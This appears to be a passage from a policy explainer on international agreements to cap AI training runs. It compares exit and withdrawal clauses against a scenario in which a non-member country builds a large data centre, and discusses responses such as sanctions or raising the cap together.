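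The plan gives experts time to learn, but if the members disagree after five years and one of them refuses an extension, the limits end whether or not AI has become safer. The term is also far longer than the pause in Gan's main example could last.

A member could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke bases that figure on a scenario in which a non-member obtains enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction of a very large AI data centre takes 12 months, but developers have finished one in about four. A member that gave notice when construction began would therefore be out of the agreement by the time the non-member could start training. About 72 per cent of the 86 agreements in an earlier study required more than four months' notice.

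The calculation assumes that members discover the building site immediately. If intelligence agencies took two months to notice it, the newcomer could start training two months before the member was free of the agreement. An even shorter notice period would help against outsiders, but would give the remaining members less warning when another member decided to race.

### A newcomer in the second year

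Suppose the United States, China and their partners have capped training, and a non-member starts building a large data centre in month 15. The members notice in month 17, and the non-member could begin training in month 19. This is plausible because Scher and colleagues expect that if only Washington and Beijing made a deal, and didn't enforce it against others, the next closest country would overtake them within a couple of years.

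| Clause | What a worried member could do |
|---|---|
| No exit clause | Leave only if all the others agree, or argue that circumstances have changed fundamentally |
| Fixed five-year term | Nothing alone before month 60 |
| Withdrawal with 4 months' notice | Leave in month 21 |
| Withdrawal with 12 months' notice | Leave in month 29 |
| Expert judgement or proven safety methods | Nothing, unless the experts happen to find that AI has become safe |
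| A single global project | Let the project train above the cap, if it exists by then |
| Conditions that a new body writes later | Wait, because the body is still at work |

Four months' notice looks best for the worried member, which would be exposed for only two months, part of which the newcomer would spend training. But the member's departure could be worse for everyone than the newcomer is. Once the United States gave notice, China would have good reason to do the same, and the two leading countries would be racing again because a third had reached a limit they were both already allowed to reach. The conditions based on safety avoid this, but a member that feels defenceless may break the agreement.

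Scher and colleagues would put pressure on the newcomer instead, first through sanctions and export controls on chips, and if necessary by disrupting its project. If this works, the agreement stays intact, but it could also lead to a war with a country that never signed it.

The naval treaty of 1936 suggests another answer, which Finke does not discuss. It let its members build bigger ships if an outsider did. Members of an AI agreement could likewise raise the cap together, just far enough to stay ahead of a newcomer. They would need a reliable estimate of what the newcomer could train, and a rule that lowered the cap again if the newcomer stopped.
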